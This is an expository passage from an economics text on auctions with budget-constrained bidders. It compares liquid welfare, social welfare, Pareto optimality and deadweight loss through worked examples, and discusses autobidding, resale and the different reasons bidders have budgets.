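The formats marked with an asterisk need an extra assumption because a bidder can bid far more than she expects to pay. Suppose bidder 1 values an item at 1, bidder 2 values it at 100, and each has a budget of 100. In one equilibrium of a second-price auction, bidder 1 bids 101 and bidder 2 bids nothing. Bidder 1 wins for free, and bidder 2 would have to pay 101 to outbid her. Liquid welfare is 1 instead of 100, and larger numbers can make the ratio arbitrarily high. Kroll and colleagues therefore consider only equilibria in which the most a bidder could have to pay for what she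 wins, given her bids, is on average no more than her contribution to liquid welfare. First-price auctions need no such assumption, so the lower ratio for second-price auctions does not show that they are safer.

The example that makes the all-pay bound tight also shows that a ratio reveals little about other objectives. Bidder 1 values an item at 1,000 and has a budget of 1/2, while bidder 2 values it at 1 and has no budget limit. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 bids a random amount between 0 and 1. Bidder 2 bids nothing 999 times out of 1,000, and otherwise also bids a random amount between 0 and 1.

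| | All-pay equilibrium | Allocation with the highest liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's chance of winning | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| Liquid welfare | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Social welfare | 999.5 | 1.5 |

In this equilibrium, liquid welfare is about a third of its maximum, which is close to the worst possible for an all-pay auction, but social welfare is within 0.05 per cent of its maximum. The equilibrium also passes the no-resale test on average, because the item always sells and bidder 1 spends her whole budget.

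A good ratio therefore shows that an auction does well on liquid welfare, but gives no reason to choose liquid welfare as the goal. Maskin's second-best auction for two identical buyers is an all-pay auction, the format with the highest ratio in the table. *Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* states that social welfare is "clearly not the correct benchmark" when bidders have budgets, but no bound of this kind could establish that. In *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017), Caragiannis and Voudouris more cautiously consider liquid welfare an appropriate measure but do not expect it to be the only one, and suggest studying the price of anarchy for others.

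### Automated bidding

Kroll and colleagues connect their results to autobidding, where software bids for advertisers and their main instruction to it is a budget. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite an estimate that such software handles more than 80 per cent of online advertising traffic. Since the software often learns from past auctions, coarse correlated equilibria are a natural way to predict its behaviour.

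Unlike the bidders in the table, the software may not maximise value minus payment. Many researchers model it as a value maximiser, which wins as much value as it can while staying within the budget and earning a minimum return on spending. For an advertiser who requires a return of $\tau_i$ in value for each unit of money, the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues defines her contribution to liquid welfare as the smaller of her budget and her value divided by $\tau_i$. A value maximiser usually spends until it reaches one of these limits. Its payment then equals its contribution, so liquid welfare equals revenue.

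Bidding software often has to bid the same multiple of the advertiser's value in every auction. Without budgets, this rule makes first-price auctions fully efficient for value maximisers. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (Liaw, Mehta and Zhu, 2023) shows that with budgets, the ratio of the best possible liquid welfare to liquid welfare in equilibrium can equal the number of bidders, so no constant bounds it.

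A version of their example has ten bidders and ten advertising slots. Bidder 1 has unlimited money, values slot 1 at 1.01 and each other slot at 0.02, and bids her full values. Each of the other bidders has a budget of 1, values slot 1 at 100 and values one slot of her own at 1. To win her own slot, one of these bidders would have to bid more than 2 per cent of its value. She would then have to bid the same percentage of her value for slot 1, which is more than 2, and would win a slot she could not afford. Bidder 1 therefore wins everything, and liquid welfare is 1.19 when about 10 is possible.

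Kroll and colleagues prove a tight ratio of 2.188 for utility maximisers who must also use a single multiplier. Part of the difference comes from what the bidders want. Bidder 1 pays her full value for every slot, which a value maximiser accepts but a utility maximiser would avoid by lowering her bids. The budget rule also matters. If the other bidders could randomise and had to stay within budget only on average, each could bid high just under half the time and win slot 1 at an affordable average cost. This would remove the bad equilibrium even if everyone were a value maximiser.

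The example also relies on bidders who value a single slot at 100 times their budget. Liaw and colleagues prove that the ratio for value maximisers is at most 2 when bidders can bid separately on each slot and no bidder values any slot at more than her budget.

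## Whether an efficiency measure must rank outcomes

Liquid welfare gives every outcome a number, whereas Pareto optimality only classifies outcomes as optimal or not. Critics of Pareto optimality consider this a serious defect. Its defenders can answer that giving outcomes a number involves weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which Pareto optimality avoids.

### Five ways to divide one good

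Suppose two bidders compete for a divisible good, and each has a budget of 1. The low bidder values the whole good at 2, and the high bidder values it at 4.

| Outcome | High bidder | Low bidder | Pareto optimal? | Social welfare | Liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to the high bidder | All, free | Nothing | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| Clinching outcome | 5/8 for 1 | 3/8 for 0.5 | Yes | 3.25 | 1.75 |
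| Market-clearing outcome | 1/2 for 1 | 1/2 for 1 | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Low-heavy split | 1/4 for 1 | 3/4, free | Yes | 2.5 | 2 |
| 90–10 gift | 9/10, free | 1/10, free | No | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The gift to the high bidder passes the no-resale test because the low bidder has nothing to sell. The next three outcomes pass because the high bidder has no money left. The 90–10 gift fails because the high bidder still has her whole budget and could buy the low bidder's tenth at any price between 2 and 4 per unit. Goel and colleagues point out that with hard budgets, checking one price in that range is enough, because a trade is possible either at all of those prices or at none. With subtler limits, such as a cap on average spending, a trade can be possible at one price and impossible at another.

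No Pareto-optimal outcome here has a lower total value than the low-heavy split. If the low bidder gets anything, the high bidder must spend her whole budget of 1, and she would rather stay out than pay that for less than a quarter of the good.

The market-clearing outcome is what both bidders would buy at a price of 2 per unit, but an auctioneer who has to ask for values cannot rely on reaching it. The low bidder gains nothing from this outcome, since she pays 1 for a half that is worth 1 to her. If she reports a value of 1.5 instead, the market-clearing price falls to 1.5. The high bidder can then afford only two thirds of the good, and the low bidder gets the other third for 0.5, a gain of 1/6. Dobzinski and Paes Leme's uniform-price auction removes this incentive to underreport by charging each bidder only about 0.69 for her half, but the outcome is then not Pareto optimal.

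### The case for a number

Dobzinski and Paes Leme object that no outcome can be "more Pareto efficient" than another. The gift to the high bidder and the low-heavy split both pass the Pareto test, although their total values are 4 and 2.5. The 90–10 gift fails, even though its total value is higher than that of three of the four outcomes that pass.

Failing the test also does not make the 90–10 gift worse than any of those four outcomes, because moving to any of them would hurt one of the bidders. It is worse only than outcomes that nobody would object to, such as the one in which the high bidder buys the low bidder's tenth for 0.3 and each gains 0.1.

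Pareto optimality's lack of a scale matters most where no truthful auction can always be Pareto optimal, for example when budgets are private. Computer scientists usually respond to such an impossibility by asking how close an auction can get to the goal. *Prior-free Auctions for Budgeted Agents* calls Pareto optimality "a condition not an objective" and says it is unclear what approximating it would mean.

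The "near" Pareto optimality of Hafalir and colleagues only compares bidders who spend their whole budget with bidders who get nothing. It is still a yes-or-no test, and a very weak one when there are two bidders. All five outcomes in the table pass because none has both a bidder who spends their whole budget and a bidder who gets nothing.

The ordinary Pareto test is just as weak when nobody has any money, since every complete division of the good passes it. Liquid welfare cannot rank these divisions either, because it is zero for all of them.

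Dobzinski and Paes Leme also complain that the uniqueness theorem leaves designers no choice. In the example, a designer who insists on truthfulness, Pareto optimality and equal treatment of the two bidders must accept the clinching outcome and its revenue of 1.5, whatever other aims she has. Dobzinski and colleagues instead find it useful to know exactly which auction qualifies.

Insisting on maximum welfare can also leave a designer with only one auction. Without budgets, VCG is the only truthful mechanism that always maximises welfare and neither charges nor pays losing bidders. But she can calculate how much welfare a different auction would lose and decide whether its other advantages are worth the loss. Pareto optimality gives her no way to make that calculation. The objection that it leaves only one auction is therefore largely the objection that it does not rank outcomes. The theorem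 behind the uniqueness objection also covers only two bidders.

### Why the numbers disagree

Comparing each party's position in an outcome with her own position in other outcomes is enough to judge whether that outcome is Pareto optimal, but not enough to rank the outcomes in the table.

| Outcome | High bidder's gain | Low bidder's gain | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to the high bidder | 4 | 0 | 0 |
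| Clinching outcome | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Market-clearing outcome | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Low-heavy split | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Social welfare ranks the gift above the clinching outcome because the high bidder gains 2.5 more from it, while the low bidder and the auctioneer together lose 1.75. Her budget of 1 is too small to compensate them, so anyone who still prefers the gift must think her gain matters more than their uncompensated losses.

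Liquid welfare gives the same gains and losses different weights. This reverses the order, except that the market-clearing outcome and the low-heavy split tie. So requiring a measure to rank outcomes does not determine which ranking to use.

Liquid welfare can fall even when everyone agrees to a change. If the high bidder buys the low bidder's tenth for 0.3 after the 90–10 gift, both bidders gain and revenue stays the same. Social welfare rises from 3.8 to 4, but liquid welfare falls from 1.2 to 1, because the high bidder was already at her cap and the low bidder's contribution of 0.2 is lost. Social welfare always rises with such a trade, because it equals the sum of everyone's gains, including revenue. Liquid welfare therefore does not refine Pareto optimality, and a designer who maximises it may have to prevent trades that both bidders want.

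Critics of Pareto optimality can accept all this and still point out that an auctioneer has to choose. If one auction leads to the gift and another to the low-heavy split, Pareto optimality gives her no reason to prefer either. She might discard every outcome that isn't Pareto optimal and rank the rest by some number. That would work for a planner who knew the bidders' values, but an auctioneer who needs a truthful auction that treats two such bidders alike would have only the clinching outcome left to rank.

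### Measuring the gains from resale

There is a way to say how badly an outcome fails the test, which is to add up what bidders could still gain by trading. Baisa and Essig Aberg (2021), in *Quantifying the Inefficiency of Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods*, imagine that a perfectly competitive resale market opens after the auction. Let $D(j)$ be the highest price at which buyers would demand a $j$th unit in this market, and $S(j)$ the lowest price at which holders would supply it. The Marshallian deadweight loss is

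$$\sum_j \max\{D(j) - S(j),\, 0\}.$$

For a divisible good, the sum becomes the area between the demand and supply curves. After the 90–10 gift, the high bidder would pay up to 4 per unit for the low bidder's tenth of the good, and the low bidder would accept 2 per unit, so the deadweight loss is 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. The deadweight loss is zero for all four Pareto-optimal outcomes, so it measures how far an outcome falls short of Pareto optimality but does not rank the Pareto-optimal outcomes.

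Social welfare and liquid welfare depend only on who gets what, but deadweight loss also depends on what bidders have paid. If each bidder gets half of the good, the three measures are as follows.

| Payment by each bidder | Social welfare | Liquid welfare | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (market-clearing outcome) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.69 (uniform-price auction) | 3 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.69 |

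The less the high bidder has paid, the more she can spend on resale. An auctioneer could therefore eliminate the deadweight loss by taking the rest of her money, without moving any of the good to her. This is a strange way to improve efficiency, and it would also make the outcome pass the no-resale test.

When budgets are hard, the deadweight loss can also be smaller than the value that resale would add. If each bidder had received half of the good for free, the high bidder would buy the other half for 1, and total value would rise by 1, while the deadweight loss is only 0.69. The demand curve understates her gain because her budget limits how much she can buy. At a price of 4 per unit, she could pay for only a quarter of the good.

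Baisa and Essig Aberg prefer this measure because they want one that also covers bidders who can borrow and, more generally, bidders who become less willing to buy as they spend more. They consider liquid welfare and the price of anarchy ill defined for such a broad class of bidders.

In one example, two bidders each value each of three units at 1. One has plenty of money, and the other has only 1 but can borrow at, say, 100 per cent interest. If the borrower wins all three units for 3, she would sell two of them for as little as 0.5 each, because every 0.5 she repays saves her another 0.5 in interest. Her rival would pay 1 for each, which is 0.5 more than she would accept, so the deadweight loss on the two units is 1. Social welfare is 3 whoever holds the units, so it does not reflect the interest that the borrower wastes.

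The objection to liquid welfare is less convincing. Although the formula needs a fixed budget, the idea behind it is the most that an all-knowing seller could collect, which can be defined without one. Such a seller could charge the borrower up to 2 for the three units, at which point she would owe another 1 in interest and break even. Liquid welfare would therefore be 2 if she got all three units and 3 if her rival did.

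Baisa and Essig Aberg also avoid assuming that bidders reach an equilibrium. They assume only that nobody uses a dominated bid, meaning one for which some other bid is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose there are $M$ units, no bidder would ever pay more than 1 for a unit, and each extra unit of money spent reduces a bidder's willingness to pay for another unit by at most $k$. Borrowing at an interest rate of $r$ gives $k = r/(1+r)$. The largest possible deadweight loss in the Vickrey auction is then

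$$\sum_{j=1}^{M-1} \frac{(M-j)k}{1-jk} \quad\text{if } k < \frac1M, \qquad\text{and } M-1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With three units and $k = 0.1$, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent, the Vickrey auction's worst case is about 0.35. Whatever the value of $k$, the worst case is 2 in a uniform-price auction, where all winners pay the highest losing bid, and 3 in an auction where winners pay their own bids. The Vickrey auction therefore has a clear advantage when borrowing is cheap. With hard budgets, however, its worst case is also 2, so the measure no longer distinguishes it from the uniform-price auction.

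In these worst cases, bidders can seriously misjudge their bids. In the uniform-price format, for example, a bidder who values every unit at 1 might bid zero for every unit after the first to keep the price down, and lose the rest to a rival who barely wants them. A price of anarchy would exclude this outcome, because the first bidder would regret her bids.

### Comparing with the best envy-free outcome

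*Prior-free Auctions for Budgeted Agents* keeps social welfare as the measure but compares it with the highest total value in any envy-free outcome, a more modest target than the maximum. Truthfulness restricts what an auction can do across different reports, so a better result for one set of values may require a worse one for another. Envy-freeness is a looser requirement that applies to each set of values separately, so every set has a best envy-free outcome to use as a benchmark.

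In the example with values of 2 and 4, let the shares be $x_H$ and $x_L$, and let the low bidder pay nothing. She does not envy the high bidder if

$$2x_L \ge 2x_H - p_H, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_H \ge 2(x_H - x_L).$$

Since the high bidder can pay at most 1, the shares can differ by at most half of the good. The best envy-free outcome gives her three quarters of the good for 1 and the low bidder a quarter for free, for a total value of 3.5. The clinching outcome has a total value of 3.25, or 93 per cent of that.

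This target excludes some of the more extreme outcomes that pass the no-resale test. The low bidder would envy the high bidder after the gift, and the high bidder would envy the low bidder after the low-heavy split. The clinching and market-clearing outcomes are envy-free.

The best envy-free outcome is Pareto optimal, and both bidders prefer it to the clinching outcome, although revenue is lower. But an auctioneer could not choose it just by asking bidders for their values, because the low bidder would gain by misreporting hers. If she claimed a value of 3.9, the permitted gap between the shares would shrink, and her free share would rise from 25 to about 37 per cent.

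To see why the clinching auction always achieves at least half of this target for a single divisible good, let bidder $k$ be the highest-value bidder who does not spend her whole budget $B$ in the clinching auction. The $k-1$ bidders above her get equal shares and she gets no more than they do, so total value is at least what an equal split among these $k$ bidders would give. None of them pays more than $v_k$ per unit, so $B \le v_k/(k-1)$. In an envy-free outcome with shares $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge \dots$, bidder $k$ must not envy bidder 1, and the shares cannot add up to more than the whole good:

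$$v_k(x_1 - x_k) \le B \le \frac{v_k}{k-1}, \qquad x_1 + (k-1)x_k \le 1.$$

Together these give $x_1 \le 2/k$. No bidder can get more than twice an equal share, so total value is at most twice what the equal split gives.

The clinching auction can come close to this limit when there are many bidders. Suppose 100 bidders each have a budget of 1, one of them values the good at a million, and the others each value it at about 99. The clinching auction gives the first bidder just over 1 per cent of the good, while the best envy-free outcome gives her 2 per cent. Welfare in both cases is far below the maximum, which would require giving her the whole good.

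The comparison also requires all bidders to have the same budget, as Dobzinski and Paes Leme note when they contrast it with liquid welfare. With unequal budgets, it is unclear what should count as envy. If the high bidder got the whole good for 0.01 and the low bidder had no money, the low bidder would want the good at that price but could not pay it.

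## What a budget says about a bidder's claim

An auctioneer who ranks outcomes has to decide how much a bidder counts when she wants the good but cannot pay for it. Suppose bidder A values an item at 10 and has a budget of 1, while bidder B values it at 5 and has a budget of 5. Counting values in full favours A, by 10 to 5, but counting them only up to the budget favours B, by 5 to 1. Pareto optimality favours neither, because whoever holds the item will keep it. A can offer only 1 for an item B values at 5, and B can offer only 5 for an item A values at 10.

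Pai and Vohra object that auction theory usually treats willingness to pay and ability to pay as the same. A bidder who has trouble raising money can pay less, but her value is still what she would pay if she had the money. Dobzinski and Paes Leme take the smaller of the two amounts and call it her "admissibility-to-pay". Under Pareto optimality, A's budget instead limits the trades she can offer, and she can claim only what others would accept in trade. A's value is 10 under all three views, but they differ on whether the 9 she cannot pay should affect who gets the item.

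### Counting her in full

Che and colleagues defend total value with one argument for goods that earn money and another for goods that people use themselves.

Suppose a licence would earn 10 for A or 5 for B, ignoring its price. If A gets it, she can pay B 6 and keep 4, so both are better off than if B had got it. Whenever values are sums of money, the allocation with the higher total leaves enough to make everyone better off. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test. Its weakness is that A may never pay the compensation, which would leave B with nothing.

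A could not share the benefit of housing or health care as she could share money, so Che and colleagues rely on an argument that Vickrey made in 1945. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the allocation with the highest total value. In the example, giving the item to A is worth 5 on average to this person, and giving it to B is worth 2.5. A's budget does not affect the calculation, because she would enjoy the item just as much whether or not she could have paid for it. Vickrey later described an immigrant choosing between two communities without knowing her place in either, and John Harsanyi proposed a similar thought experiment that allowed for differences in people's preferences.

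### When money is worth more to some people

Che and colleagues assume that an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone. This matters because values are amounts of money, and otherwise they do not measure benefit on a common scale. Let $\lambda_i$ be the benefit that bidder $i$ gets from one more unit of money, and $\lambda_0$ the benefit of one more unit of revenue. Someone ignorant of her own position would then want to maximise

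$$\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i x_i - p_i) + \lambda_0 \sum_i p_i.$$

If all the weights are equal, the payments cancel and only social welfare is left. If the weights differ, it also matters who pays and who receives the money.

Suppose B's value and budget are both 12 instead of 5, and money is worth twice as much to A as to B. Giving the item to B now maximises total value, by 12 to 10, but A would benefit more from it, by 20 to 12. If the auctioneer can sell the item to B for 11 and give A the money, that is better for both than giving A the item, because A's benefit is 22 and B still gains 1. If the money would not reach A or anyone in her position, giving her the item is better. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) therefore puts a separate weight on a planner's profit. This weight should be low if political constraints prevent the planner from redistributing in other ways.

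Whether high values should count for more or less depends on why they are high. In *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024), willingness to pay depends on both taste and income. If people who would pay more tend to be richer, their values deserve less weight. Their values can deserve more weight only if strong tastes, rather than high incomes, mainly explain their willingness to pay. According to *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, high willingness to pay is likely to go with a low weight in housing and education, and with a high weight in childcare, disability care and goods that people buy less of as they get richer.

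Vickrey's argument therefore still holds when money is worth more to some people than to others, but it then supports a weighted total instead of the plain one. The argument about earnings needs no weights, because it compares each person's position only with her own position under another allocation. But it works only if A pays B. Otherwise, the auctioneer must again decide whose gain matters more.

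None of this supports the cap. If money is worth more to the poor, A's value of 10 understates her claim, and capping that value at 1 understates her claim even more.

### Bidders who bring money

Dobzinski and Paes Leme favour bidders who bring money because such bidders keep a market healthy, and they point out that real markets already encourage wealthier participants to enter. This gives the platform a reason to favour B however much A would benefit from the item. They do not argue that B would benefit more than A.

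The clearest counterexample is hospital beds, which Dobzinski and Paes Leme exclude. They write that favouring patients for their ability to pay would be "morally repugnant". If A needs the bed to survive and B wants a more comfortable recovery, maximising liquid welfare still means giving the bed to B if she can pay more. Dobzinski and Paes Leme give no general rule for which settings suit their measure, but the answer seems to depend on the seller's duties. An advertising platform may pursue its own interests, whereas a hospital owes something to its patients. If so, the cap is also hard to defend for a government that allocates housing or licences, unless raising money is one of its aims.

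Finster and colleagues agree that a small business might gain a great deal from an advertisement, but that only its ability to pay can matter to a platform run for profit. Their other application, the exchange of financial assets, offers a stronger reason to respect budgets. Iceland's government planned an auction in which holders of blocked accounts could exchange them for cash or bonds. A holder's budget in such an exchange is the nominal value of what she hands in. She may want twice as many bonds, but she has no claim to them, because her budget measures the size of her claim.

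Even so, Finster and colleagues count values in full. They accept that welfare beyond budgets may matter more when bidders are individuals with unequal endowments, or socially indispensable businesses with unequal access to capital.

### Why resale does not settle the matter

There would be no need to choose between these views if trade after the auction always moved the item to whoever values it most. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely will trade until no gains remain, so the initial assignment does not affect efficiency. Che and colleagues report that opponents of the auction design favoured by the US Federal Communications Commission used this theorem to argue against it. These opponents claimed that the design would not affect who ended up with the radio spectrum licences, so revenue should be the only goal in selling them.

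With budgets, the theorem's conclusion can fail, but only if B gets the item first. If A gets the item and turns out to value it at only 3, B will buy it from her for between 3 and 5. If B gets it and A values it at 10, A cannot afford to buy it. A planner who does not know the values therefore does better to give the item first to the bidder with less money. This is why a lottery with resale produces more total value than a market. In Maskin's example, resale failed because the seller did not know what the other buyer would pay. Here it fails even if everyone knows all the values and budgets.

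A resale market after an ordinary sale does not change the final allocation, even if buyers expect it in advance. In that case, prices in the two markets would have to be equal, since otherwise people would switch to the market with the better price.

The lottery with resale also falls short of the highest total, because a poor person who has a high value but loses the lottery cannot afford to buy a unit from a winner. If the lottery has a price, she may be unable to enter.

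### The missing loan

A could buy the licence from B if somebody lent her the money or if B accepted a share of her future earnings. If she promised B 7 of the 10 she will earn, B would gain 2 and A would gain 3. Letting B keep the licence is therefore not Pareto optimal if such a promise counts as a feasible alternative. Under the hard-budget definition it does not count, because A may pay no more than 1.

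In Che and colleagues' comparison, the market and the lottery with resale are both Pareto optimal only if people cannot transfer the benefit they get from the good. If they can, neither is Pareto optimal, because some of the good goes to people who would earn less from it than others would, and giving it to those others and sharing the extra earnings could make everyone better off. The standard theorem that competitive markets are Pareto optimal does not apply here, because it requires a market for everything people might want to trade, and there is no market for loans.

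It matters why this market is missing. Che and colleagues give several reasons:

- A lender may be unable to verify what the licence earns, so the borrower could keep the proceeds.
- An asset that serves as collateral may lose value if the borrower neglects it.
- Profits may depend on effort that no contract can enforce.
- Education and the right to immigrate are hard to use as collateral, and nobody can easily predict what they will earn.

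If no lender, including the state, could solve these problems, A's promise to B is worthless. The outcome in which B keeps the licence is then Pareto optimal in a meaningful sense, because no workable arrangement would leave both better off. If a public lender or better courts could solve the problems, the same outcome wastes the difference between 10 and 5, even by the standard of unanimous consent. People who judge by consent therefore need to know how credit markets fail before they can judge the auction, but people who count values in full do not, because A would earn 10 in either case.

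### Budgets as the cost of borrowing

So far, A's budget has reflected her circumstances. The case for counting her in full is strongest, at least for a public seller, when she cannot pay more because she earns little or was refused credit. But many budgets have other causes.

*Optimal auctions with endogenous budgets* (Baisa and Rabinovich, 2016) studies bidders who can borrow any amount at a cost. Each bidder learns her value, decides how much to borrow, and then bids. She pays the cost of borrowing even if she loses. Bidders with higher values borrow more and bid more, so in a first-price, second-price or all-pay auction the item always goes to the bidder with the highest value, which is not always the case when budgets are fixed.

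Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and borrowing costs 100 per cent interest. The equations of Baisa and Rabinovich then give these averages:

| Auction | Winner's value | Borrowing costs | Revenue | Bidders' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| First-price | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.333 |
| Second-price | 0.667 | 0.264 | 0.069 | 0.333 |

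Bidders gain the same amount in all three auctions. The seller earns the most in the all-pay auction because bidders need to borrow less and the seller receives the saving. Social welfare is the same in every row, so it does not reflect the borrowing costs. The sensible measure here is total value minus the cost of finance, which is highest in the all-pay auction. Capping values at the amounts borrowed would be a mistake, because those amounts depend on the auction format.

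This result assumes that everyone borrows on the same terms. If A paid much more for credit than B, B could win despite having a lower value, and the problem of fixed budgets would partly return.

### Budgets as instructions to an employee

A company may also limit its bidder because it does not trust her. In *Optimally constraining a bidder using a simple budget* (Burkett, 2016), a firm employs a manager who knows more about an asset than the firm does but also values it more, perhaps because running it would benefit her personally. The firm could require wasteful paperwork before high bids, or pay the manager to bid less. Burkett shows that a simple spending limit is better than any such scheme under certain conditions on the firm's beliefs, and that these conditions do not depend on the auction format.

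Suppose the manager's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the asset is worth 80 per cent of that to the firm, and the firm bids in a second-price auction. Raising a limit of $L$ slightly matters only when the manager's value is above $L$ and the price is about $L$. The firm should therefore raise the limit until $L$ equals the asset's average worth to the firm in those cases:

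$$L = 0.8 \times \frac{1+L}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac23.$$

If the manager's value is 1, the asset is worth 0.8 to the firm, which is more than the limit. If her value is 0.7, it is worth only 0.56. Whenever the limit binds, it matches the firm's value on average, whereas the manager's own value is always too high. This is the best case for the cap, but for a different reason from the one Dobzinski and Paes Leme give. The budget is evidence of what the asset is worth to the firm, so even someone who wants to count the firm's value in full has reason to use the budget.

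The limit is a less reliable guide in a first-price auction, where bidders bid below their values and a firm has to set a lower limit to restrain its manager. In *An experiment on auctions with endogenous budget constraints*, Ausubel, Burkett and Filiz-Ozbay (2017) found that laboratory participants who set budgets for a bidder chose significantly lower ones in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, whether the bidder was a person or a computer. A firm could therefore contribute less to liquid welfare in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction for the same asset.

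Burkett (2015), in *Endogenous budget constraints in auctions*, also finds that when firms set budgets for this reason, first-price and second-price auctions generally have the same outcomes as in models without budgets. Such budgets therefore do not create the conflict between total value and Pareto optimality that fixed budgets do.

### Budgets as a bargaining move

Large firms sometimes set budgets well below what they could pay. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders*, give the example of GTE, a telephone company that bid for American spectrum licences. Its management based the bidding team's budget partly on what the licences were worth, and the team spent much of its preparation estimating rivals' budgets.

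Benoît and Krishna show that a bidder can gain from having a small budget. Two items, worth 10 and 6 to each of two bidders, go on sale one after the other in ascending auctions. If both bidders bring budgets of 16, each item sells for its full value and neither bidder gains. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 brings 11 and bidder 2 brings only 5. Bidder 1 could win both items for 5 each and gain 6, but she gains just as much by letting bidder 2 have the first item for 5 and taking the second for free. Bidder 2 then gains 5, and revenue falls from 16 to 5.

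With two bidders and two items, at least one bidder chooses a budget below the value of the more valuable item in every equilibrium without randomisation, unless the items are worth far more together than apart. The budget need not be a firm commitment, since the result is the same if bidders can phone for more money during the auction at a trivial cost. The result depends on having several items, because with a single item a bidder never benefits from bringing less than the item is worth to her. With three bidders, there are also equilibria in which nobody limits her budget.

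If the auctioneer caps values at these budgets, the equilibrium has a liquid welfare of 5 + 6 = 11, although total value is 16 and both bidders could have paid in full. Bidder 2's value is counted at half only because she chose to look poor. Since neither bidder lacks money, the case for counting values in full needs no argument about fairness here.

Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, avoid this problem by redefining the cap. In their model, advertisers choose the budgets they give their bidding software, but liquid welfare depends on the most each advertiser would be willing to pay for what she gets, given how much she dislikes spending money. In Benoît and Krishna's example, liquid welfare is then 16. If everyone has to borrow at the same interest rate $r$, liquid welfare equals total value divided by $1+r$, so it ranks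 allocations exactly as total value does. The two rankings differ only when some bidders find it harder than others to pay.

Strategic budgets are not always harmful. Feng and colleagues prove that liquid welfare is at least half of its maximum in any equilibrium where advertisers do not randomise. If advertisers can set a maximum bid but not a budget, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers, because they cannot protect themselves against unexpectedly high spending.

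### Budgets that depend on rivals

A budget can also change with the outcome of the auction. In *Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities on Budgets*, budgets grow with the amount that rivals receive, as in herding or conspicuous consumption. If bidder $i$'s rivals receive a total of $\sum_{j \ne i} x_j$, her budget is

$$B_i = \alpha_i \sum_{j \ne i} x_j,$$

where $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly she responds.

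Suppose A values the whole of a divisible good at 10, B values it at 4, and $\alpha_i$ is 1 for both. If A gets everything, B has nothing for A to respond to, so A's budget is zero. Liquid welfare is then also zero, although social welfare is at its maximum of 10. An equal split achieves the maximum liquid welfare of 1.

Requiring consent also gives strange results. If A and B each start with half the good for free, A can buy at most another tenth. She would then hold 0.6 and have a budget of 0.4, which is what that tenth is worth to B. Any larger purchase would reduce her budget below the price, even if she had plenty of money in the bank. In this model, a bidder's value stays fixed while her budget changes with her rivals' purchases, so her value is the better guide to her claim.
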